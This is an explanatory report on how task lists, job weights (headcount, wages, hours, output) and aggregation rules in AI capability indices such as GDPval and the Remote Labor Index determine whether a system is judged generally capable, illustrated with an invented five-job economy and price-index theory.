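# How weighting and aggregation choices determine whether an AI counts as generally capable

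## What a capability index is and what it is used to decide

A capability index is a single number that combines an AI system's scores on many tasks. Companies, researchers and journalists rely on such numbers, openly or not, when they claim that a system can do "most" of the work people do, or that it is some percentage of the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI usually means an AI that matches people at nearly all mental work.

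Whether an AI can do "most" of the work in an economy has no answer until someone decides how much each occupation should count, and a better test of the AI can't decide that. Suppose an economy has ten occupations, and a system can do everything that six of them involve and nothing in the other four. The six employ a fifth of the workforce. The system can do most of the work if every occupation counts equally, but not if each counts in proportion to the number of people it employs. Two people who give different answers may agree on every fact about what the system can do and disagree only about how to weight the occupations.

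### The formula and its terms

A *task* is a piece of work on which someone can test a system, such as reconciling an invoice or rewiring a socket. A *score* is how well the system does on a task or group of tasks, here from 0 to 1, with 1 the human standard. A *weight* is the share of the index that a task or group carries, and the weights sum to one. The *aggregation rule* is the formula that turns the weighted scores into one number. The commonest rule is the arithmetic mean, which multiplies each score by its weight and adds up the results:

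index = (weight₁ × score₁) + (weight₂ × score₂) + … + (weightₙ × scoreₙ)

The *threshold* is the index value at which a system counts as generally capable, or at which a developer has crossed some agreed limit. The *verdict* is the yes-or-no decision made by comparing the index with the threshold.

*The AI Transformation Gap Index (AITG)* (2026) contains a capability index of this form. It is a weighted sum of scores on seven benchmarks (standard tests for AI systems), and it rose from 0.520 in 2022 to 0.748 in 2024. Each score is the best published on that benchmark at the time, and the best scores may come from different systems. The 0.748 therefore describes the state of the field and probably overstates the capability of the best single model.

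The weights and the aggregation rule are separate assumptions. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) gives each its own parameter, and either can be changed without changing the other. The first controls how far the importance of an activity is concentrated in a few capabilities. The second controls compensability, the degree to which high scores can make up for low ones. At one setting of the second parameter, the rule is the arithmetic mean, under which strengths offset weaknesses in direct proportion. At lower settings, a low score lowers the result more.

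Published indices fall into a few main kinds. Some measure the share of jobs, tasks or projects on a list that a system can do. Some average scores across cognitive domains. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), for example, uses ten domains weighted at 10% each. Others use statistics to fit a scale to benchmark results, as the Epoch Capabilities Index from the research group Epoch AI does.

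Claims that an AI can do "most work" are claims about a share of work, and the Remote Labor Index measures one such share. *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, from the Center for AI Safety, explains that AI agents attempt real freelance projects, from architecture to audio, and human evaluators compare each result with the one a paid professional delivered. The index is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good, so each project scores 1 or 0 and all projects have the same weight. The Decoder reports that the 240 projects are worth $144,000 in total and that the best rate rose from 2.5% at launch to 16.1% eight months later, with Anthropic's Fable 5 in the lead. Weighting the projects by price would be just as defensible as weighting them equally, and it could raise or lower the 16.1%, depending on whether Fable 5 succeeded on the expensive projects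 or the cheap ones.

### One economy and two systems

An index of all work needs a list of that work, which for the United States is usually O*NET, the Occupational Information Network. This free catalogue, sponsored by the Department of Labor and updated every quarter, covers 923 occupations. The department describes it as covering both what an occupation demands of the worker (knowledge, skills, abilities) and how the work gets done. It contains more than 19,000 task statements, an average of about twenty per occupation. These link to some 2,000 detailed work activities, which are grouped into 325 broader activities and then 41 general ones. A task list doesn't show how many people work in an occupation or what they are paid, so an occupation with a long entry may be a small part of the economy.

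A small invented economy shows the consequences and can be checked by hand. It has five job groups, 100 workers and a catalogue of 100 tasks. Two invented AI systems, P and Q, have taken the same tests. P is excellent at desk work but nearly useless at work done from a van, while Q is middling at everything.

| Job group | Listed tasks | Workers | Average wage ($ thousand a year) | Share of all wages | Score of P | Score of Q |
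|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software and analysis | 40 | 10 | 72 | 19.4% | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Office | 20 | 25 | 24 | 16.1% | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Care and teaching | 15 | 30 | 30 | 24.2% | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Trades and transport | 15 | 30 | 30 | 24.2% | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Management and law | 10 | 5 | 120 | 16.1% | 0.7 | 0.5 |

*Task-count weights* are proportional to the number of tasks each group has in the catalogue. With these weights, P's index is 0.40 × 0.9 + 0.20 × 0.8 + 0.15 × 0.3 + 0.15 × 0.1 + 0.10 × 0.7, or 65%. *Headcount weights* are proportional to the number of workers in each group. With these, the same five scores give 0.10 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.30 × 0.3 + 0.30 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.7, or 44.5%. *Wage-bill weights* are each group's share of all wages, calculated from the number of workers times their pay, and they give P an index of 51%.

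If the threshold is 50%, the plainest reading of "most", the same P passes comfortably by task count, passes narrowly by wage bill and fails by headcount.

The fall from 65% to 44.5% comes from the first line of the table. Software and analysis makes up 40% of the catalogue but employs 10% of the workers, so switching to headcount moves 30 points of weight away from P's best score. This lowers the index by 27 points, and the other four groups together add back 6.5.

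Q passes all three times, with 54.5% by task count, 51.1% by wage bill and 50.5% by headcount. Its index is steadier than P's because a weighted average cannot fall outside the range of the scores that go into it. Different weights could put P anywhere from 10% to 90%, but Q only between 40% and 60%. Q still passes only narrowly by headcount. If its score in care and teaching fell from 0.50 to 0.48, as it could easily do with a slightly different set of test questions, the index would drop to 49.9%.

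The column a buyer uses also determines which system looks more capable overall. P leads by more than ten points on task count, the two are nearly level on the wage bill, and Q leads by six points on headcount.

Real systems have looked more like P than Q. Hendrycks and colleagues call the cognitive profile of the 2025 models "jagged", with strong results in domains that reward knowledge and very weak ones in long-term memory. If the models are similarly uneven across jobs, the choice of weights matters most for the kind of system people are arguing about.

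Published indices use all three weightings. *The Delegation Divide* (2026), an index of how much work people could hand to AI agents, weights tasks within each occupation and then weights the occupations by employment, across 146 countries. *The Iceberg Index* (2025) measures the wage value of the tasks that AI systems can technically perform. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) starts from each sector's share of US output and uses employment only to divide that share among the sector's occupations. It argues against wage-bill weights because wages already enter its measure of what a piece of work is worth, so using them again would give well-paid occupations extra influence. That is a good reason for this index, but it doesn't apply to an index whose scores contain no prices.

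### What hangs on the verdict

On 3 September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and said that the model likely marks the onset of AGI, as Franzen (2026) reported in *'Welcome to the AGI era': OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*. OpenAI's charter defines AGI by performance at "most economically valuable work", so the claim seems to be about the share of work the model can do. But at the launch briefing OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing", as Siegler (2026) quotes in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*. Asked whether this was a formal declaration, Brockman said that the term no longer had a contractual trigger attached and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". His remarks include no task list, weights or threshold, which makes the claim hard to confirm or refute.

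For years, OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft provided that Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows the wording from 2019 to its end. Such a clause needs a more precise threshold than "most". According to press reports in December 2024, the two companies had agreed that AGI would be achieved when OpenAI's systems could generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. An accountant could check that figure, but it has very little to do with how many kinds of work a system can do, since one hugely profitable product would be enough. In October 2025 OpenAI announced that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI, which left the panel to decide how to weight different kinds of work. The companies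 dropped the dependence on AGI altogether in April 2026.

Other definitions change several parts of the index at once. In *AGI*, METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, uses the term for AI that automates "the vast majority of non-physical work at an expert level". Compared with OpenAI's charter, "non-physical" shortens the task list, "vast majority" raises the threshold and "expert level" makes a score of 1 harder to earn. The shorter list would help system P, which scores lowest on trades and transport, but the other two changes would hurt it. We can't determine the net effect without numbers.

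Thresholds also matter to people who want to slow AI down. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* for comparing developers by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and for using it to inform shared safety standards. Under this proposal, as Anthropic's chief science officer Kaplan (2026) summarizes it in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, each laboratory would adopt "common limits" and not cross one until its ability to understand and monitor AI behavior had reached a given milestone. A wrong judgment about whether a model has reached a limit could lead a laboratory to train a system that nobody is ready to supervise, or to halt one unnecessarily.

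Perplexity is not a capability index in the sense above, because it isn't built from a list of tasks. It still involves weighting, because it is calculated from an average over a body of text. The mix of text determines the weights, so a model that predicts program code well looks better on text that contains more code. Kaplan also notes that perplexity applies to the raw model and does not depend on the later stage of reinforcement learning, which teaches a model to write code and solve science problems, among other things. Two models with the same perplexity can therefore differ considerably in the work they can do.

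### What price statisticians already know

People who measure prices have worked the longest on how to combine unlike things into one number. In 1707 an Oxford student stood to lose a fellowship because a fifteenth-century rule capped a fellow's income at five pounds. William Fleetwood collected old prices, averaged their changes and showed how far the value of five pounds had shifted over 260 years. The case involved an index, a threshold and a decision that affected the student's livelihood.

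Index number theory, the field that grew out of such exercises, now has more than a hundred formulas for a price index, and they can give different results for the same data. Suppose one price doubles and another halves. The ratios of new price to old are 2 and 0.5. Their arithmetic mean is 1.25, which indicates 25% inflation. Their geometric mean, the square root of 2 × 0.5, is 1, which indicates no inflation. Developers of an AI index must also choose an aggregation rule when they combine a score of 0.9 in software with a score of 0.1 in trades.

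The date of the weights also matters. A price index weighted by last decade's shopping basket tends to overstate inflation, and one weighted by today's basket tends to understate it, because people buy less of whatever has become more expensive. The problem may well be worse for AI, since the systems being measured can change what work people do and how much they are paid. Statisticians also have formal tests for index formulas. One requires that the result stay the same when the units change, such as from kilograms to pounds. An AI index can fail this test if it adds accuracy on one benchmark to completion time on another.

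Unlike a price index, a capability index has no obvious source of weights. To measure the cost of living, a statistician can weight goods by what households spent on them. Wages are the closest equivalent for capabilities, but they measure what employers pay for an hour of nursing or programming, which is only one of the things a person might mean by how much that work counts.

Someone who builds or judges a capability index faces the choices in roughly this order. The first are which tasks to list and how to divide each job among them. Next are whether to weight jobs by headcount, pay or output, and how to update those weights as AI changes wages and employment. The builder then puts the scores on a common scale and decides how far strengths may offset weaknesses, or whether to let benchmark data set the weights instead. After setting the threshold, the builder tests the verdict against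 other reasonable weights, as in the three columns for P, and decides what anyone may still claim about a system whose verdict changes.

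## Listing the tasks and dividing each job among them

A plain average over all the items on a list weights each type of task by its number of items, even if the index's builder never wrote any weights down. If a test set has 70 programming problems, 25 office problems and 5 management problems, programming makes up 70% of the index, perhaps only because programming problems are easy to write and mark.

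### Where the test items are

Real test sets come close to those proportions. In March 2026, Zora Wang and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University and Stanford University compared the tests that AI developers use with the work that Americans do. According to The Decoder's *AI agent benchmarks obsess over coding*, they mapped 43 agent benchmarks, which test whether an AI system can carry out multi-step tasks, to the 1,016 occupations in O\*NET's full classification. The benchmarks contain 72,342 tasks, so the researchers sampled more than 10,000. *Toward Agent Benchmarks That Reflect Human Work* reports that a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, matched each sampled task to all the work activities and skills it involved. For example, it matched the instruction "implement bubble sort" to writing and maintaining computer programs.

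Three large groups of occupations compare as follows:

| Occupational group | Matched benchmark tasks | US workers (millions) | Tasks per million workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer and mathematical | 8,622 | 5.2 | 1,658 |
| Office and administrative support | 3,186 | 18.2 | 175 |
| Management | 676 | 11.0 | 61 |

Computing has 27 times as many test tasks per worker as management. If a system succeeds on 90% of the computing tasks and 30% of the others, its average over all the tasks in the table is 71%. Weighting each group by its number of workers would lower that average to 39%.

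The researchers used every task from benchmarks with fewer than 300 tasks, and about 300 tasks from most of the larger ones, so no single huge benchmark dominates these counts. The lean toward computing therefore comes mostly from the number of benchmarks about software. An average over all 72,342 tasks could lean more or less toward computing than these counts do.

Some of the study's percentages need correcting. Computer and mathematical occupations make up 3.4% of US employment, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Major occupational groups as a percentage of total employment, May 2025* (2026), not the 7.6% the study reports. The study's own count of 5.2 million workers in these occupations would be 7.6% of only 68 million people, less than half the American workforce. The correction widens the mismatch between test tasks and employment, because this field has the most test tasks.

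Management is the most telling gap. The researchers estimate that 88% of management work is digital, yet they put management at 1.4% of benchmark tasks. The 1.4% figure also looks wrong, because if the 676 management tasks in the table were 1.4% of the total, there would be about 48,000 matches, or nearly five for every sampled task. A share of 3% or 4% is more plausible, but that is still only about half of management's 7.2% share of employment.

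The researchers attribute the uneven coverage to developers' preference for tasks that are easy to specify and check. Among skills, "Working with Computers" has 6,840 benchmark tasks, while guiding and motivating subordinates has none. A builder can correct a lopsided count by reweighting, but not an empty category, because it has no score to weight. Together, the 43 benchmarks cover 56.5% of the work activities in the study, which includes only activities that people do on a computer.

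### How GDPval chose its tasks

OpenAI's benchmark *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US gross domestic product (GDP). From each sector, it takes the five occupations with the highest total wages among those whose work is mostly digital, except in retail trade, which supplied only four, for a total of 44. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 30 tasks for each occupation, modeled on their own work. To score a system, other professionals compare its result with a human expert's without being told which is which.

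To find the mostly digital occupations, OpenAI had its model GPT-4o label each O\*NET task as digital or not. An occupation qualified if digital tasks made up at least 60% of its total task weight, where each task's weight was the average of its O\*NET ratings for relevance, importance and frequency. The task weights therefore helped determine which occupations made the list. Registered nurses qualified, but they might not have if tasks had been weighted by hours, since paperwork can account for many of a nurse's listed tasks but only a small part of a shift.

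GDPval gives every occupation on its list the same weight. General and operations managers earn a total of $477 billion a year and concierges earn $1.8 billion, but each occupation has 30 tasks and makes up 2.3% of the index. Tasks also count equally, however long they take. Among the 220 tasks that OpenAI published, the shortest takes a professional half an hour and the longest takes 100 hours. The 2025 models that Patwardhan and colleagues tested did best on tasks of under two hours and steadily worse as tasks grew longer, so weighting tasks by hours would have lowered their scores.

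The list excludes manual labor and tasks that depend on extensive tacit knowledge, personal data, proprietary software or communication between people. A nurse's work therefore appears in GDPval as documents such as care plans, and a system can score well on "registered nurses" without being able to deal with a patient. The 60% rule also gives an occupation that is 60% digital the same weight as any other included occupation, but gives no weight to one that is 59% digital. OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) calls the cutoff "a starting point" and says later versions will add more occupations and more interactive tasks.

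The sector rule also removes occupations, because the nine sectors produce only about 76% of GDP. Together, the rules leave GDPval with no occupation from food preparation, transportation, healthcare support, construction, repair, cleaning or teaching. These groups employ 39.5% of American workers, based on Bureau of Labor Statistics employment shares.

If a similar cut limits the invented economy's list to software, office work and management, 60 of the 100 workers drop out. P's index by headcount rises from 44.5% to 81%, and Q's from 50.5% to 59%. No change of weights in the previous section moved P's index that far. An index of digital work is reasonable, and 81% fairly describes P's ability at that work, but it would be misleading to say that P can do 81% of the work in the economy.

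Coverage figures also depend on how finely the catalogue divides the work. The 220 test items in the published part of GDPval cover 26 of O\*NET's 41 general work activities (63%), but only 208 of the 1,470 O\*NET tasks that Patwardhan and colleagues counted (14%).

A benchmark builder could also ignore the size of the economy and list the tasks that workers most want to be rid of. The research institute ACTION describes JobBench, from researchers at the University of Washington, as a benchmark of this kind. Success on such a list is good evidence that an AI is useful to the people who do the work, but weak evidence of how much of all work it can do, because the list omits the tasks people want to keep.

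### Splitting one entry into three

Even a complete list gives no natural weights, since whoever writes the catalogue decides how finely to describe each job. In the invented economy, care and teaching has 15 entries, and so does trades and transport. Suppose a more conscientious editor splits each entry into three. "Fit electrical wiring" becomes entries for planning the circuit, running the cable and testing the result. Each group now has 45 entries, the catalogue has 160, and P's index by task count is

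(40 × 0.9 + 20 × 0.8 + 45 × 0.3 + 45 × 0.1 + 10 × 0.7) ÷ 160 = 48%.

P falls from 65% to below the 50% threshold, although the AI, the workers and the work haven't changed. Q falls only from 54.5% to 50.9%, so it still passes and is now higher than P. P would be exactly 50% if each of the two groups had 40 entries. Splitting the 40 software entries into 80 instead would have raised P to 72%.

A task list can overrepresent some kinds of work without anyone cheating, because writers describe familiar work in more detail than unfamiliar work, and fields that attract many test developers end up with many tests. A company could also improve its system's score deliberately by adding variants of tasks the system already does well.

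One remedy is for the builder to average the scores within each job group and then average the groups. Splitting an entry then has no effect as long as the group's average stays the same. With the five groups at 20% each, P scores 56% and Q 52%, however many entries each group has. Hendrycks and colleagues' ten cognitive domains, at 10% each, work this way, as do GDPval's equal-sized occupations.

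The drawback is that the number of groups now matters as much as the number of tasks did. If the builder separates trades from transport and P scores 0.1 on each, there are six groups and P drops to 48%. Still, a reader can inspect and argue about five or six groups, which is hardly possible with thousands of catalogue entries.

The other remedy is to make near-duplicates share their weight, but *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces* (Berriaud and Wattenhofer, 2025) shows that this is harder than it sounds. Suppose a test has one task on rewiring a socket and three on reconciling invoices, in dollars, euros and pounds. A plain average gives the invoice tasks 75% of the weight. If near-duplicates share a single portion, the socket task gets half and the invoice tasks split the other half. When the three invoice tasks are equally similar to one another, symmetry requires that each get a sixth.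 But if the euro and pound tasks are almost identical and the dollar task is very slightly different, the dollar task counts as one of two variants and gets a quarter, while the euro and pound tasks get an eighth each. A tiny change in similarity has raised the dollar task's weight from a sixth to a quarter, twice the weight of tasks that are nearly the same.

Berriaud and Wattenhofer propose a weaker requirement. Adding a near-duplicate may shift weights among the tasks close to it, but tasks beyond a chosen distance must keep almost exactly the weight they had. Nearly identical tasks must have nearly equal weights, small edits to a task must have small effects, and every task must keep some weight. They prove that rules with all these properties exist when each task is a point in ordinary geometric space, and they show how to approximate the weights by random sampling. A builder who uses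 such a rule can keep adding tests without letting whoever adds the most control the index.

The method cannot determine the distance between two tasks, and Berriaud and Wattenhofer leave that choice to the builder. Drafting a legal brief is close to drafting a grant application if distance is based on the skills involved, but far from it if distance is based on the knowledge required. The argument about weights therefore becomes an argument about similarity, which may be easier to settle.

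Merging duplicate tasks can also discard information. Patwardhan and colleagues had to combine two O\*NET occupations, special education teachers in kindergartens and in elementary schools. The two lists share 17 tasks, and another 26 tasks appear on only one list. O\*NET had no task ratings for these occupations, so the researchers weighted each task by the number of times it appeared. This gave the shared tasks 57% of the combined occupation's weight, compared with 40% if the duplicates had been merged. The double counting seems right because both kinds of teacher do the shared tasks. Anyone building a task list has to know why a task appears twice before deciding whether to remove the duplicate.

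### Weights inside a job

Each job group's score in the table for P and Q already averages over tasks. P's 0.8 for office work could mean that it can do 16 of 20 listed tasks. How good P is at the job then depends on how much of the job the other four make up, which researchers have estimated using several kinds of weight.

Giving every task equal weight is simplest, but it counts keeping records as much a part of a barber's job as cutting hair. A common refinement uses O\*NET's division of tasks into core and supplemental. A task is core if at least 67% of workers in the occupation call it relevant and they rate its importance at 3 or more out of 5. Eloundou and colleagues gave core tasks a weight of 1 and supplemental tasks 0.5 in their 2024 ranking of occupations by exposure to AI, which became the best known of its kind.

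Other researchers use the importance ratings directly. O\*NET asks workers to rate how important each task is without defining "important." Barbers give high ratings to both sterilizing their instruments and cutting hair, though they surely spend far more time cutting hair. Frequency ratings have a different weakness, since they count a phone call and a day's data analysis as one occurrence each.

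For a claim about the share of work an AI can do, the natural weight for each task is its share of working time. O\*NET doesn't record this share, but *Estimating Time Spent on Work Tasks* (Hatgis-Kessell, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) estimates it for nearly 18,000 tasks in 876 occupations.

### From frequency to hours

Their starting point is that the time a worker spends on a task in a day equals the number of times the worker does it multiplied by how long it takes each time:

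time share = frequency per day × hours per occurrence.

The frequency comes from O\*NET's surveys, in which workers choose from seven bands. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues convert these bands into occurrences per day, so "hourly or more" becomes 7, "several times daily" becomes 2, "daily" becomes 1, and the rarer bands become fractions. They then average these values over the workers who answered.

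The duration is the hard part to estimate because no public data set includes it. The researchers first asked a language model for the hours, but its answers added up to longer working weeks than people have. Comparing tasks is easier, so for every pair of tasks in an occupation, they asked GPT-5.2 which one takes a typical worker longer to do once. They discarded pairs that the model rated as equal, couldn't compare or judged with less than 70% confidence. They combined the remaining answers into a ranking with the Copeland method, a voting rule based on how many pairwise contests each option wins.

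The last step converts the ranking into hours using a linear program, a calculation that makes some quantity as large as possible within a set of constraints. The times for all tasks must add up to seven hours a day, which leaves an hour of the usual eight for breaks and unlisted activities. Each task must also take longer than the one ranked below it by at least a fixed margin. Within these constraints, the program maximizes the gap between the longest and shortest task times.

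A small invented job shows how much this last step contributes. An office worker answers emails hourly, takes calls several times a day and writes one report a day. If e, c and r are the hours that one email, one call and one report take, then

7e + 2c + r = 7.

The ranking puts the report above the call and the call above the email, with a minimum margin of half an hour. One solution gives 0.5 hours to an email, 1 to a call and 1.5 to the report, which makes the report 21% of the day. Another gives no time to an email, 0.5 hours to a call and 6 to the report, which makes the report 86% of the day. An AI that can only write the report can therefore do about a fifth of the job under the first solution and most of it under the second. The program returns the second solution because it has the largest gap.

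A bigger margin leaves fewer solutions. With a margin of 1.75 hours there is only one, in which the report takes 3.5 hours, or half the day. With any larger margin there are none. Real occupations have about twenty tasks each, so the margins quickly add up to more than seven hours. When that happened, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues removed ranking constraints, starting with the shortest task, until there was a solution. They had to do this for 64% of occupations.

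They also tested how much freedom the constraints leave. For each occupation, they searched for the solution that differed most from their own. On average it differed by 1.5 hours in a seven-hour day, and in the worst case by about six hours, so the constraints determine very little for some occupations. Their conclusions about exposure barely changed when they replaced the largest-gap goal with one that spreads time as evenly as possible. This is only somewhat reassuring, because the margin had already ruled out most of the alternatives and the researchers chose its size themselves.

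### The check against workers

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues asked workers in five occupations (human resources managers, lawyers, secretaries, software developers and customer service representatives) to compare the same kinds of pairs. After removing careless answers, they had 52 workers, 10 or 11 per occupation. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree on every pair and 0 when they are unrelated. Tau between the estimated ranking and the workers' combined ranking ranged from 0.50 to 0.66, which means they agreed on roughly 75% to 83% of pairs. The agreement was statistically significant in four occupations and narrowly missed significance in customer service. Individual workers agreed with their colleagues' combined ranking about as well as the estimated ranking did.

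So GPT-5.2 ranks tasks by duration about as well as a typical worker, at least in these desk jobs. The check included nobody who works with patients, pupils or machinery. It also tested only the order of the tasks, and as the invented office job shows, the same order is possible with very different hours for each task.

The researchers report a moderate correlation (0.55) with time shares that Tamkin and McCrory obtained by asking a language model directly. This adds little evidence, because the researchers chose the 70% confidence cutoff partly to raise the correlation with those estimates.

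The frequency estimates have two further weaknesses. The method assumes that how often workers do a task is unrelated to how long it takes them, but faster workers may well do it more often. The method also counts the top frequency band as seven occurrences a day, however many there really are. A customer service representative who answers sixty calls a day is counted as answering seven, and since a call ranks as a short task, the program is likely to assign calls too few hours. This probably biases the estimates against quick, repetitive work.

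### What time weights change

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues applied their weights to exposure, meaning whether AI could at least halve the time a task takes at equal quality. Exposure is a judgment about tasks rather than a test score, but the arithmetic for combining tasks into a job is the same. For massage therapists, 44% of tasks are exposed under core and supplemental weights, but these tasks, such as writing treatment plans, keeping records and referring clients, take up an estimated 16% of working time. For forest and conservation workers, the exposed share falls from 29% under core and supplemental weights to about 4% when tasks are weighted by time.

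Actuaries move the other way, from 37% to 89%. Many of their catalogue entries are brief dealings with other people, such as negotiating terms or explaining a contract change, but they spend most of the day on calculation and analysis. In general, time weights lower exposure for most occupations and raise it for the most exposed.

Time weights also replace 11 of the 25 most exposed occupations. Nine of the 11 that leave the list are clerical or customer service jobs, including telemarketers and bookkeeping clerks. The jobs that join it include actuaries, statisticians, economists and judicial law clerks. Leaving the list doesn't always mean that a job is less exposed. Bookkeeping clerks' exposure rose from 76% to 80% under time weights, but they and three other occupations left because others rose further. Where exposure did fall, as it did for customer service representatives (from 83% to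 78%), the drops were mostly small, and the cap of seven occurrences a day may account for some of them. The evidence for placing analytical jobs near the top is therefore stronger than the evidence for moving clerical jobs down.

The estimates also allow a comparison with the older weights:

| Weight inside the job | Agreement with estimated time shares |
|---|---|
| Core or supplemental | Explains 1.3% of the variation in time |
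| Importance | Rankings significantly correlated in 504 of 876 occupations |
| Frequency | Significantly correlated in 131 occupations, on average negatively |
| Importance × frequency, core tasks only | Significantly correlated in 575 occupations |

Core tasks take an average of 0.38 hours a day and supplemental tasks 0.25, a ratio of about 1.5 to 1, compared with 2 to 1 in the usual weights. Frequency does worst because the tasks people do most often tend to be short. For a builder who wants to avoid language models, importance times frequency looks like the best substitute. But the yardstick in this table is itself an estimate, so errors in it may partly explain a low figure.

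If the four office tasks P fails at in the invented economy are the long ones and take up half of an office worker's day, P's score for office work falls from 0.8 to 0.5. Its index with wage-bill weights then drops from 51%, a narrow pass, to 46%, a fail, even though the weights between the job groups haven't changed.

Weighting tasks by time makes them easy to combine with weights between jobs. Multiplying the number of workers by the share of their day spent on a task gives a quantity of labor, and multiplying that by their wage gives its cost. An importance rating of 4 out of 5 has no unit that would allow this. But time is a poor guide to whether an AI can do a job on its own. Landing takes up a few minutes of a pilot's day, so a system that can do everything except land an aircraft would score above 90% by time, but no airline could let it fly alone. Giving landing a bigger weight would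 only partly help, because in any weighted average, high scores on the other tasks can still offset a failure at landing.

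## Weighting jobs by headcount, pay or output

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". "Economically valuable" could be a filter or a weight. If it is a filter, all work that somebody would pay for counts, and the system must outperform humans at more than half of it, with that half measured in occupations, workers or hours. If it is a weight, an hour of surgery counts for more than an hour of stacking shelves, and the unit is dollars.

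Some definitions avoid the need to weight jobs. METR mentions one that ties AGI to 10% growth in world GDP, which already adds up paid work in money. But the growth could come years after the capability if companies are slow to adopt AI, and the test would miss a system that could do most work but cost too much to run.

### Five weights and what each one counts

The invented economy needs two more assumptions. Office workers and care and teaching workers put in 30 hours a week, and everyone else puts in 40. Each group's output equals its wages, except in trades and transport, where output is twice wages because trucks and machines contribute as much as the workers do.

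| Weight | What the index measures | P | Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal per job group | Share of the kinds of job | 56.0% | 52.0% |
| Headcount | Share of the workforce's jobs | 44.5% | 50.5% |
| Hours | Share of working time | 43.2% | 49.9% |
| Wage bill | Share of what employers pay for | 51.3% | 51.1% |
| Output | Share of production | 43.2% | 49.0% |

With a threshold of 50%, P passes on two of the five weightings and Q on three.

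Headcount is the natural choice for measuring how many people AI could affect, and *The Delegation Divide* uses it. Employment figures are good, and the calculation doesn't require prices. The main objection is that headcount doesn't reflect how much people work or what their work is worth, so someone who works one shift a week counts as much as a surgeon who works six.

Weighting jobs by hours worked corrects for part-time work, and that correction is enough to push Q below the threshold. It is also compatible with the time shares that Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues estimated within jobs. But hours measure effort rather than results. If better software halved bookkeepers' hours, bookkeeping would count for less even though the same books were kept.

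An advantage of weighting jobs by total wages is that wages are prices employers actually pay. A firm that pays a manager $120,000 presumably expects the manager's work to be worth at least that much. *The Iceberg Index* uses wages in this way. The main objection is that pay also depends on factors other than the value of the work, such as bargaining power.

Output comes closest to what an economist would mean by "economically valuable", and it can give weight to productive work that is badly paid. *Joules-to-GDP* starts from output. But output includes rent and profit as well as labor income. Real estate produces 13.8% of US GDP, according to Patwardhan and colleagues, but its five occupations in GDPval earn only $62 billion a year, or 2% of the roughly $3 trillion that all 44 occupations earn. Those five occupations get 18% of the weight if each sector is weighted by its share of the nine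 sectors' output. Much of the difference is rent on buildings, which neither property managers nor AI systems produce by working.

Weighting every occupation equally suits the word "general" because it rewards breadth and prevents any single large occupation from deciding the result. GDPval weights occupations this way. The main objection, which also applies to counting tasks, is that whoever draws up the catalogue decides how many occupations there are.

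### Why pay and headcount disagree

The gap between the wage-bill and headcount indices has a simple formula. Let n be a job's share of all workers, w its average pay, w̄ the average pay of all workers, and s the system's score on the job. The job's share of all wages is n × w/w̄. Subtracting one index from the other gives

wage-bill index − headcount index = Σ n × (w/w̄ − 1) × s.

The terms n × (w/w̄ − 1) add up to zero, because some jobs' gain in weight is other jobs' loss. Subtracting the average score s̄ from every s therefore changes nothing, and the gap becomes

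Σ n × (w/w̄ − 1) × (s − s̄) = covariance of relative pay and score.

A covariance is positive when two quantities tend to be above average together. So wage-bill weights raise the index of a system that does best at well-paid work, and lower the index of one that does best at badly paid work. For P, average pay is $37,200 and the average score is 0.445:

| Job group | Share of workers | Relative pay minus 1 | P's score minus average | Contribution (points) |
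|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software and analysis | 10% | +0.94 | +0.455 | +4.3 |
| Office | 25% | −0.35 | +0.355 | −3.1 |
| Care and teaching | 30% | −0.19 | −0.145 | +0.8 |
| Trades and transport | 30% | −0.19 | −0.345 | +2.0 |
| Management and law | 5% | +2.23 | +0.255 | +2.8 |

The contributions add up to 6.8 points, the difference between 44.5% and 51.3%. Office work contributes in the opposite direction because P is good at it and it pays badly.

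A covariance equals the correlation multiplied by the two standard deviations. For P, the correlation between pay and score is 0.35, and the standard deviations are 0.62 for relative pay and 0.31 for scores, giving a covariance of 0.068, or a gap of 6.8 points. The pay data are the same for Q, but its scores have a standard deviation of only 0.08 and a correlation with pay of 0.13, so its gap is 0.6 points. If all jobs paid the same, or a system scored the same on all of them, weighting by pay and weighting by headcount would give the same average.

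Wage-bill weights also make whether P passes depend heavily on a few people. The five workers in management and law earn 16% of all wages. If P's score on their work fell from 0.7 to 0.6, its wage-bill index would drop to 49.7% and P would fail. Its headcount index would fall by only half a point.

### Counting dollars or counting people

Price statisticians have argued about the same choice since the late 1950s, when the economist Sigbert Prais showed that a consumer price index is an average of each household's inflation rate, weighted by its spending. A family that spends $100,000 a year has four times the influence of one that spends $25,000. Statisticians call such an index "plutocratic", and one that weights every household equally "democratic". *Whose Inflation?* (Ley, 2005) reports an estimate that the US index for 1990 best matched a household at the 75th percentile of spending.

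Ley also derives the difference in weights as a covariance. The weight of bread in the plutocratic index minus its weight in the democratic one equals the covariance, across households, between total spending and the share of the budget spent on bread. Replacing households with jobs, spending with pay and budget shares with scores gives the formula for P.

The two weightings give different inflation rates only if households spend different amounts, rich and poor households buy different things, and the prices of those things change at different rates. The gap can therefore change direction. In Spain, the plutocratic rate was 0.11 points above the democratic one in 1993, 0.08 points below it in 1994 and 0.13 points above it in 1997, all with weights from the same household survey. The AI gap could reverse just as easily if a new model improved mainly at low-paid office work, so a small gap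 for one model doesn't mean the gap will be small for the next.

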